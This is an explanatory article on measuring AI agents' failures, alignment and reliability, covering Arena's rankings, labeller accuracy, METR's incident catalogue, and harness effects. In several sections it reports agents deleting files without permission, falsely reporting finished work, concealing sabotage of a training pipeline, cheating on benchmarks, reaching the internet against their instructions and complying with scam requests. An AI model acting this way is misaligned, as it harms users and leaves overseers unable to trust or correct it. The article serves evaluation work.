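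The failure rate also depends on how Arena combines sessions. If one session has one failure in two commands and another has one in 98, pooling the commands gives a rate of 2%. Averaging the two sessions' rates gives 25.5%, because the short session counts as much as the long one. The formula behind Agent Arena's launch scores uses one outcome per session, which suggests that Arena averages session rates, but the changelog doesn't confirm this.

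Some selection bias probably remains. A session without bash commands has no failure rate, and the model helps decide whether to use bash. If one model uses bash for everything and another uses it only for difficult jobs, their failure rates still come from different kinds of work.

### Whose fault was the failure?

Both versions of the signal depend on separating the agent's mistakes from faults in its environment. Some errors are easy to classify, such as a misspelt folder name (the agent's mistake) or a network outage (an environment fault), but many could be either. If a program runs out of memory, the machine may be too small, or the agent may have loaded a huge file when it needed only one column. A "command not found" error may mean that the agent invented a program, or that it reasonably expected a common one that wasn't installed.

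Blame for an error can also shift from the environment to the agent during a session. The first failed download may be due to a broken connection, but by the fifth identical attempt the agent should have tried something else. Rules that match error messages can't detect this shift, because the message is the same each time. A labeller that reads the earlier commands has a better chance of detecting it.

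Evaluators can also rerun the command on a fresh copy of the machine. If it works there, the original fault was more likely temporary. If it fails again, the agent may have made a mistake, or the machine may lack something the job requires. Checking whether other agents lost access to the same service at the same time would help identify outages.

Environment faults would do little harm to the ranking if they affected every command equally. Adding 2 percentage points to every model's failure rate would move models at 3% and 5% to 5% and 7%, leaving the gap unchanged. But some agents use fault-prone parts of the environment more than others. If outages cause 4% of network commands to fail, they add 2 points to the failure rate of an agent that uses the network in half its commands, but only 0.4 points for one that uses it in a tenth. Random assignment can't separate that difference from the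 models' own mistakes.

A language model that assigns blame will also make mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags 2% of good commands. An agent that actually fails 4% of the time would get a measured rate of 5.5%, and one that fails 1% of the time would get 2.9%. The ranking is correct, but more than two-thirds of the better agent's recorded failures would be false alarms. As agents improve, false alarms make up a growing share of recorded failures.

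The ranking can be wrong if the labeller makes more mistakes with some agents than with others. For example, one agent might write "this test should fail until I fix the bug" before running a test, which makes it clear that the failure is expected. Another might run the same test without comment and have a failure recorded against it. Arena says in its changelog that the new method is more accurate but gives no error rates. Checking the labeller against a sample of commands marked by programmers, separately for each model, would show whether its error rate differs between models.

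### What happened to tool hallucination

Arena's help page still listed tool hallucination among the five signals on 8 October, but its Coding Index of 22 November did not. The change may have come with the update of 18 November. The index page doesn't explain the omission, and the index covers only coding. Arena had a separate Tool Use ranking by then, which could include invented tools.

At launch, Arena said it would retire signals that "age out of relevance", and tool hallucination is a plausible candidate. Once nearly every model names its tools correctly, the signal can't distinguish between them. If the average model failed 0.5% of tasks on this signal, even a perfect model would gain only half a point on it, which would add 0.1 points to the overall score, an equal average of five signals. Claude Opus 4.8 (High) was in sixth place on 13 August with an overall score of +9.78%, so its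 five signals added up to about 49 points. At that failure rate, at most half a point of the 49 could have come from avoiding invented tools.

The signal could still matter for weak models after it stops separating strong ones. A model that garbles its tool requests in 30% of tasks would score about 30 points below average on this signal, which would take 6 points off its overall score. Dropping the signal would remove that penalty, although users would probably still reject much of the model's work, because an agent that can't write a valid request for `write_file` can't save the bakery's page.

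## Unauthorised actions and false claims of completion

An agent might name every tool correctly but still delete the bakery owner's customer list to tidy a folder, then report that it tested the order form when it didn't. The owner would probably approve the work, but an evaluator who reads the trace can find both failures.

On 8 October 2026, Arena launched the Alignment Index, a ranking based on failures of this kind. In AI research, alignment means how far a system does what people intend. The Index compared 27 models on three signals over about 90,000 real agent sessions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the signals in *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*.

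| Signal | What counts as a failure | Example from the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | The agent does something the user didn't ask for | Deletes the customer list while saving a page |
| False attribution | The agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source | Says a sales figure came from the national statistics office when it came from a blog |
| Deceptive completion | The agent falsely claims to have finished the task | Says the order form works when it sends orders nowhere |

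Arena's examples of consequential failures are agents that deleted files without permission and agents that claimed to have run checks they had not. Arena had earlier used "bluffing" to mean presenting incomplete work as complete.

The Index covers agents' claims about their own work, which Arena's factuality check leaves out. An agent fails for false attribution if it gives the wrong source for a correct sales figure, but not if it accurately copies a wrong figure from a bad website.

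### The leading models

Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. The order is very different on Arena's Coding Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) came first and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) came thirteenth. The Coding Index includes none of the three alignment signals, so a false report lowers a model's coding score only indirectly, for example when the user notices and complains.

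Arena's changelogs don't describe how it labels sessions for the Alignment Index or how it turns the three signals into a score. A language model probably did most of the labelling, since people could hardly have read 90,000 traces. Arena has also used a language model to label bash failures since 12 October.

Arena also found that alignment improves from one generation of models to the next. This could be because newer models are more honest or because they are more skilled, since an agent can only make a false claim of completion about work it hasn't completed. Suppose an older model fails 40% of its tasks and a newer one fails 10%, and each claims to have completed one in ten of the tasks it fails. The older model makes false claims in 4% of all tasks and the newer one in 1%, although they are equally honest about their failures. These rates are enough for a buyer who wants fewer false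 reports, but testing whether models are becoming more honest requires the rate per failed task. Comparing that rate between models suffers from post-assignment selection, because the newer model fails mostly on harder tasks.

CheatBench, a controlled test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often agents take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Claude Opus 5.5 does well on both CheatBench and Arena's ranking, but Grok does well only on Arena's.

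IT Brew doesn't name the version of Grok, so it may not be the one Arena praised. Even if it is, both results could be right. Users' folders rarely contain an answer key, so ordinary work seldom shows whether an agent would use one. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the cheating. A model's behaviour could therefore differ between two harnesses with different system prompts.

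Live sessions have an advantage for measuring misconduct because agents are less likely to recognise them as tests. Arena gave this as a reason for its work on alignment, but agents that recognise Arena's harness could still behave better than usual.

It also isn't obvious that three kinds of failure belong under one name. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) offers some support for grouping them. It tested 24 models on 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios and found that models which did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others (a general factor). But those behaviours ranged from honesty to accepting human control, so the result doesn't show that careful attribution and careful file handling in particular go together.

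### Mistake or deception

The name "deceptive completion" implies that the agent knew its claim was false, but a false claim alone doesn't prove this. In the invented log from the bakery's website, `tail` hid a crash in the price check. If the agent then told the owner that every price was correct, it would be wrong without being dishonest.

To tell a mistake from a deception, the evaluator has to look at what information the agent had when it made the claim. If an agent reported success even though its latest input included a message that a check had crashed, deception is more plausible, though the agent could have overlooked the message. In a long session, the harness may have replaced earlier messages with a summary that wrongly recorded the check as passed, in which case the agent would be repeating the harness's mistake.

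UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly points out that a model may delete important material because its instructions conflict or it misunderstands them, as well as because it is working against the user. The institute's researchers therefore change features of a model's environment and measure how often the model breaks the rules in each version.

An evaluator could do the same with a saved copy of the bakery session, running one version in which `tail` hides the crash and another in which the error message is visible. If the agent makes the false claim only when the message is hidden, the hidden error explains the claim. If it makes the claim equally often in both versions, either it is ignoring the check's result or it would have reported success whatever happened.

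Whether an agent discloses that it broke a rule can also be revealing. Anthropic describes an experiment in which models worked as agents inside an AI laboratory. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced values that a training pipeline needed with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without authorisation but disclosed what they had done, so the people running the laboratory could correct the changes before relying on the results.

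### Permission and severity

Users rarely list everything an agent may do. If the bakery owner asks the agent to clean up her website folder, it can reasonably delete a duplicate photo but not her customer list. It is unclear whether the agent may delete last year's price list. She may have kept it for her tax records, or she may have asked for the clean-up to get rid of files like that one.

A labeller that treats every action the user didn't request as unauthorised would flag an agent for creating a temporary file, while a labeller that allows anything useful for the task might accept deleting the price list. Permission can also come from an earlier message or from the system prompt, so a labeller that reads only the last few turns will sometimes flag an action the user had already allowed.

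An agent can avoid most of these doubts by asking before it deletes or sends anything. An agent that asks before every small step would score well on the metric for unauthorised actions but be tiresome to use. Asking makes most sense when the user can't undo the action, such as sending an email to every customer.

A user can authorise an action that other people would find unacceptable, such as writing scam messages. Arena published a separate ranking for such cases on 3 December 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The agents worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer with no internet access, and other models graded the results.

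The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They complied more often with requests for scams (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%). When an agent's first response was a tool call, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began with text. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused in the end but had already taken an action, which a labeller that read only the final message would miss.

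These results come from staged runs without a person who could follow up, so they don't show how often live agents cause such harm. But they include a kind of failure that the unauthorised-actions signal could easily miss.

A simple count of unauthorised actions also doesn't measure severity, so a deleted scratch file counts the same as a deleted database. Suppose that, in every 1,000 sessions, and without permission, model A deletes ten scratch files and model B deletes one customer database. B's failure rate is a tenth of A's, but most users would prefer A.

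*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate study of real coding sessions, uses a language model to mark each failure as severe or not. A failure is severe if it is flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or has significant consequences, such as destruction that is hard to reverse. The model also marks close decisions as a "tough call", so readers can see how much a rate depends on borderline cases. The study found severe overselling, in which agents exaggerate what they have achieved, in 1.8% of sessions.

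Counting only severe failures makes the ranking more relevant to users but less precise. If Arena had divided its 90,000 sessions equally, each model would have had about 3,300. A model with no severe failures in 3,300 sessions could still have a true rate as high as about one in 1,100, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company running 100,000 sessions a year would expect about 90 severe failures.

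### When most flags are wrong

Even with a clear definition, most of a labeller's flags can be false alarms when failures are rare, as in the earlier example of bash failures. A labeller's sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of clean sessions it leaves unflagged. The labeller in that example had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The table shows how it would label 10,000 sessions if an agent failed in 1% of them.

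| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sessions without a failure | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All sessions | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The labeller flags 2.88% of sessions, but fewer than a third of those flags are correct. Sessions without a failure are so common that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than the real failures do.

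The false alarms also make differences between models look smaller than they are. If a second agent failed twice as often as the first, the labeller would flag 3.76% of its sessions, which is only 1.3 times the first agent's rate.

If the evaluator knows the labeller's accuracy, a standard correction from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true rate. Let $\pi$ be the true failure rate, $f$ the share of sessions flagged, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Flags come from real failures and from false alarms, so

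$$f = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

For the first agent, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1%. For the second, it is (0.0376 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 2%, so the twofold difference reappears.

When failures are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the true specificity were 98.5% instead of 98%, the same 2.88% flag rate would imply a failure rate of about 1.6%. At 97.5%, it would imply about 0.4%. Measuring specificity to within half a point takes about 3,000 sessions that people have confirmed to be free of failures. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because 3,000 random sessions would contain only about 30 real failures, which is enough to estimate it only to within about 11 points either way.

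The correction also does not remove chance variation. With 3,300 sessions per model, the gap between 2.88% and 3.76% has a margin of error of about 0.86 points, so the evaluator could barely tell the two agents apart. With perfect labels, the gap would be one point, with a margin of error of less than 0.6 points.

An automated labeller can agree well with people overall and still be poor at finding rare failures. The *Alignment Leaderboard*, which tests 37 behaviours, reports a correlation of 0.84 between its automated scores and human ones, but an F1 score of 0.33 on the rarer criteria that make a model fail. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real failures that the labeller catches, and a perfect score is 1. If the two shares were equal, two-thirds of the flags would be wrong and the labeller would miss two-thirds of the failures. Publishing only the correlation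 would make the labeller look much better at finding these failures than it is.

Some disagreements come from an unclear rule rather than careless reading. For example, an instruction to flag disclosure of customer data doesn't settle whether a first name on a cake order counts. Human reviewers might disagree about that too, so an evaluator should report how often they agree with each other before treating their labels as correct.

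Having people review every flag would fix this with less work than measuring specificity precisely. At a rate of 2.88%, 90,000 sessions would produce about 2,600 flags, which a small team could read. If the reviewers are right, they would confirm failures in 0.9% of the first agent's sessions and 1.8% of the second's. Both rates are slightly too low because the labeller missed some failures, but the second is again twice the first.

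### When accuracy differs by model

The standard correction assumes that the labeller is equally accurate for every model. If it isn't, the correction can reverse the ranking. In this example, the evaluator measured the labeller's accuracy on model A and used those figures for all three models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 40% |
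| Specificity | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Share of sessions flagged | 2.88% | 3.87% | 2.76% |
| Failure rate after A's correction | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Model B looks twice as bad as Model A, although they fail equally often. Model B may summarise its work so briefly that the labeller overlooks tests it ran. Model C looks best but is the worst, perhaps because its false reports are detailed and convincing. Random assignment can't correct this, because the differences in labelling error come from how each model writes.

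Having people review the flags would correct B's score by removing its extra false alarms, but it wouldn't correct C's. Reviewers would confirm failures in 0.8% of C's sessions and 0.9% of A's, so C would still look slightly better. To find the failures the labeller missed, they would also have to read a random sample of unflagged sessions from each model. Checking 3,000 of these for each of 27 models would take 81,000 reviews, almost as many as there are sessions in the Index. Smaller samples would at least reveal large differences in the labeller's accuracy between models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a validated labeller and still warned against using its results to compare models.

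A language model may also be biased towards its own work. In a study published on 30 September 2026, Arena found that AI judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose them. If people chose a model's response in 40 of 100 comparisons, for example, a judge with that bias would choose its own in 68. The human votes provide a baseline, since a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, in which case people would prefer them too.

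*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, which made it hard to separate bias from real differences in quality. Human votes only partly solve this, because the judge is right to disagree with people when they believe a confident but false answer and it doesn't.

A judge's incompetence can also look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that judges may favour their own answers to questions they got wrong, but that they would misjudge those questions even if neither answer were theirs. Allowing for this could reduce the error in measuring self-preference by 89.6%. The incompetence is still a problem when judges evaluate agents. A labeller that couldn't have built the order form itself may be unable to tell whether another agent finished it, so its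 mistakes would be concentrated in the hardest tasks.

The 70% figure doesn't apply to the Alignment Index, because Arena's study concerns choosing between responses, while the index requires deciding whether one agent misbehaved. But a model could plausibly judge reports written in its own style more leniently. An evaluator can test for this by having models from several companies label the same sessions. If each model labels fewer failures in its own company's agents than the other models do, favouritism is a likely cause.

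Judges trained on human votes have a different weakness, because they learn to overlook what the voters overlooked. Since 30 July 2026, Arena has offered AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models, programs trained to predict which response people would prefer. Arena trained these on millions of its users' preferences, and they can compare new models without waiting for fresh votes. Suppose two agents give the owner identical order forms that neither has tested. One agent says "tested and working" and the other says "I couldn't test this". The second is more honest, but many people would choose the first, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn to prefer the false report.

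### Incidents one at a time

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examines individual failures instead of estimating rates. In June 2026, its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

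These scores resemble Arena's signals for unauthorised actions and deceptive completion, but METR requires stronger evidence of intent. An agent that deleted a customer list because it misunderstood "clean up" wouldn't belong in METR's catalogue. Examining whole cases also shows which failures occur together. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. Separate rates for the two failures wouldn't show this overlap.

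METR grades overreach and deception in four tiers, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The scale runs from acts within the bounds of the task, through evading routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. This separates a casual lie from an elaborate cover-up, but it doesn't measure damage, since an agent could destroy a valuable database without evading any security.

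Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Self-preference is a possible concern because 21 of the incidents come from Anthropic's reports on its own Claude models, and seven of those involve Claude Opus 4.7 itself. The model only adjusts scores within a tier, which limits the effect.

The catalogue can't show which models misbehave most. METR took 18 incidents from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Claude Mythos Preview accounts for 13 of the public cases because Anthropic wrote about them. A developer that published nothing would have no public cases, however its models behaved. METR also doesn't know how many sessions the incidents came from, so it can't calculate a rate.

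In five of the incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies could have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

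### Failures that leave little evidence

An evaluator with complete logs can still miss failures. Anthropic searched its records for incidents in which Claude had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests, after being told it was in a simulation without internet access. The first automated search missed the transcripts of a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs such as web addresses selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

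Anthropic's task was easier than Arena's because internet access leaves recognisable text in a transcript. But an agent's false statement that it tested the order form looks the same as a true one, so a labeller has to search the rest of the trace for the test. If the agent ran a test too weak to find the fault, the trace will appear to support its claim.

Some claims of completion can be verified only by checking the finished work. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could run commands and communicate with other people. In several cases, the agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. A labeller that compared the report only with the agent's earlier messages could have accepted it. At the bakery, someone would have to place an order through the form and see whether it arrived.

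## Whether a score holds for repeat runs, other harnesses and other users

If a test order placed through the bakery's form arrives, the agent has succeeded once, in one harness, for one user. The owner may want the same job done every week, run the same model in a different harness, or ask for work unlike any in the sessions used to score it. A live ranking helps her only to the extent that its results hold under those conditions.

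### Repeat runs

Suppose two agents both succeed on 70% of tasks. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 70% and fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of success each time it tries any task. A live task happens only once, so Agent Arena would give both agents the same score. But if the owner wants an updated price list every Friday, she'll soon learn whether the steady agent can produce it, whereas she'll have to check every list from the erratic agent.

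Evaluators who can repeat tasks use two measures to tell such agents apart. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If every try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \quad\text{and}\quad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

For the erratic agent, the two measures move apart quickly.

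| Number of tries | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 2.8% |

The steady agent scores 70% on both pass@k and pass^k, however many times it tries. Pass@k is the relevant measure for someone who wants a logo and can pick the best of ten drafts, and pass^k for someone who wants payroll done correctly every month.

To estimate these measures, an evaluator runs each task several times and looks at every group of $k$ runs. If three of five runs succeed, there are ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of those pairs, so pass^2 for that task is 30%. At least one run succeeds in nine, so pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% would give 36%, a method that on average overstates pass^2.

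Real agents are only partly consistent from run to run. Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents* ran 103 tasks three times each. In Snowflake's own harness, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 73.8% of runs and passed 64.1% of tasks on all three. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have passed only about 40% of them all three times, so most of its failures came from particular tasks. Still, it must have passed between 15% and 29% of tasks on some runs and failed them on others.

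Arena could get part of this information by saving a user's opening request and files and rerunning them with the same model. The rest of the session is harder to rerun because the user's later messages responded to what the agent did the first time. A simulated user could write new messages, as in *SWE-Together*.

### Princeton's reliability tracker

The most detailed study of repeat runs is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them.

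| Dimension | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded requests | Whether it still succeeds when conditions change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Whether its stated confidence matches its results |
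| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | How often it breaks rules, and how badly |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. It also used 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times.

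Outcome consistency for a task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the metric is useful only alongside a success rate. For example, the least accurate agent on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has 16.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 71.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.71.

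An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five got the same consistency score as three. Four readers spotted the mistake, and Princeton corrected the scores.

To measure robustness to faults, the team caused faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. With a probability of 0.2, its software made a tool return an error, reject the agent's login or fail in a similar way. The score is the agent's accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1, so an agent that drops from 70% to 63% scores 0.9. Thirteen of the 15 agents scored at least 0.92.

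With injected faults, the evaluator knows that the environment caused the failure, which is often unclear in a live trace. Every agent also faces the same rate of faults. But the score is a ratio, so an agent that rarely succeeds can still do well on it, as the least accurate agent did with a perfect 1.00.

Rewording the request caused more trouble than broken tools did. The team had a language model write five paraphrases of each task, and the agents' scores for handling them ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. At the bakery, an agent might succeed when told "show that we're shut on Mondays" but fail when told "take Monday off the opening hours". A live platform gets each user's own wording, so its average score includes this weakness, but it can't separate failures caused by the wording from those caused by the task itself.

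To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after every task how confident it was. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help the user decide which work to check. Discrimination measures whether the agent reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. The Brier score, which covers both calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) over the tasks.

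By that formula, an agent with 80% accuracy that always reported 80% confidence would score 0.84. The tracker's most accurate agent succeeded 80.0% of the time but scored 0.81, slightly lower than if it had always reported 80% confidence. Recent models are better calibrated than older ones, but Rabanser and colleagues found no clear improvement in discrimination on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse on it.

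The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is the average of its scores for outcomes, actions and resources, robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The total excludes safety, which the team scores separately as 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. High-severity violations count as 1, medium ones as 0.5 and low ones as 0.25. An agent that committed a high-severity violation in one task out of a hundred would score 0.99, and averaging that with the other dimensions would hide the harm almost completely.

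The team's main finding is that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

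Some of this contrast comes from the scales. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Every agent already scores at least 0.84 on robustness, so a third of the total has little room to rise. The total also falls when an agent reaches the right answer by a different route, which matters to an auditor but probably not to someone who wants a poster made. The low outcome consistency is more worrying, because an agent that did a job correctly yesterday may fail at it today.

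The team set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero where a model allowed it. Many products use a higher setting, so their agents may vary more from run to run than the ones tested.

### What the logs revealed

An agent can get a high pass^k by passing a test the wrong way every time, so repeating the test doesn't expose the problem. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total, and used a language model to help inspect the logs for four of the benchmarks. They found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and looked up the answer.

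In the airline tasks, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card. The team also found a data leak in one of the harnesses when reading the logs, and threw out that harness's results. Another benchmark's prompt included an instruction not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even when they had found the right information, so their low scores partly reflected how literally they took that instruction.

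The Princeton team later found similar leaks in its own GAIA tests. Each task's folder also contained the answer, and some file paths included the benchmark's name. Agents also found copies of the answers online. The team fixed these leaks before publishing its final results.

Live sessions mostly avoid such leaks, but the model behind a name can still differ between runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model without notice, and that some resellers serve differently compressed versions under the same name. Running all the repeats within a few days reduces the risk, but that isn't possible for a live ranking that pools months of sessions.

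### The same model in other harnesses

Agent Arena runs every model in Arena's own harness. Design Arena's *Agentic Harness* describes a similar approach on another public platform, where all models start with the same project template and core tools. A shared setup makes the comparison between models fair, but a developer who picks the top model will probably run it in Claude Code, Codex or her own harness, with a different system prompt and different tools.

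The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on a small set of coding problems from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, solved 46% of them in SWE-Agent, a harness specialised for coding, but only 12% in a general-purpose one. Another model that solved 30% would rank below GPT-5 if GPT-5's SWE-Agent score were used, and above it if the general-purpose score were used.

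Other coding studies mostly find much smaller differences in success. *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of UC Berkeley and Arena, tested seven models in each of three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi). Each of the 21 pairings attempted the same 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 three times, with a limit of 100 turns. To compare costs, the team applied one fixed price list to the tokens each run used. Success hardly changed with the harness, but the cost of reaching the same quality differed by up to a factor of five.

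With only 30 tasks per benchmark, the study could have missed a modest difference in success. A success rate near 60% would have a margin of error of roughly 10 to 18 points, depending on how often the three runs of a task agree. Running every harness on the same tasks narrows the margin for comparisons between them, but probably not to one or two points.

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a larger study that supports this. Researchers at Shandong University ran five models in three harnesses on nearly 500 coding tasks. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines, had success rates within five points of each other, and OpenCode did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses and rerunning the same setup each changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Someone who tried each harness once could easily mistake that random variation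 for an effect of the harness.

Changing the harness affects cost far more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. The harness changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while each model's success rate varied by no more than 8 percentage points. In tests by the Belgian research centre imec, an open model used about 445 million input tokens in Claude Code and 330.5 million in Codex, but solved only one more task in Claude Code. Agent Arena's cost figures therefore apply only to its own harness, even if its success ranking holds in others.

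Behavioural signals may also carry over to other harnesses less well than success does. Vats and Golev found that each harness had its own pattern of failure that appeared with both models. Agents in Goose mostly failed through bad reasoning. In OpenHands they tended to fail at checking their work or run out of turns, and in OpenCode they got stuck in idle loops or ran out of time. If a harness can cause an agent to loop or skip its checks, it can also change how many commands fail and how often users complain. Two models might then solve the same number of tasks in another harness but swap places on bash reliability.

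### When the best model depends on the harness

Changing the harness can alter the ranking only if some models gain more from the change than others. For example, a harness that makes the agent check its work after every step should help a model that often reports success too early more than one that already checks everything.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness could not retry a failed tool call or shorten a long history. The improved harness could do both, and the full harness also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

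| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

A different model came first in each harness. GLM-5.1 gained 13 points between the minimal and full versions, while the other two models gained 8.5 each. Readers of a leaderboard that used only one harness would not have seen that the winner depended on the choice of harness.

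But each figure comes from only two runs of 100 tasks. Kimi K2.6 leads in the improved harness by one success out of 200 runs, and GLM-5.1 leads in the full harness by four. Differences that small could easily disappear in a rerun. The table illustrates well how model and harness can interact, but it is weak evidence that the ranking of these three models depends on the harness.

Other studies have also found signs that models and harnesses interact. *How good is your harness?*, another ICML 2026 paper, statistically separated the effects of models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. Snowflake found that Claude Opus 5 did about 4 points worse in Claude Code than in CoCo, Snowflake's harness, while Claude Sonnet 5 did equally well in both. Snowflake sells CoCo, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

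*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested two models on 80 private coding tasks and found no statistically significant advantage for either in its own maker's harness, although developers often assume there is one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The margins of error still allow a real advantage of several points either way.

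Zhang and colleagues accept a comparison between models if the evaluator either runs every model in the same harness and discloses its details, or tests at least two models in at least two harnesses. Arena could test whether its ranking holds in a second harness by randomly assigning some sessions to one. It might include only the top five models, so that each combination of model and harness gets enough sessions. If the ranking stayed the same, buyers would have much more reason to trust it in harnesses that Arena hasn't tried.

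### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that harnesses produced 7.8 times as much variance in success as models did. *How good is your harness?* found that picking the best harness gained about as much as picking the best model, but HarnessTax found that the harness had almost no effect on success. The studies varied different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

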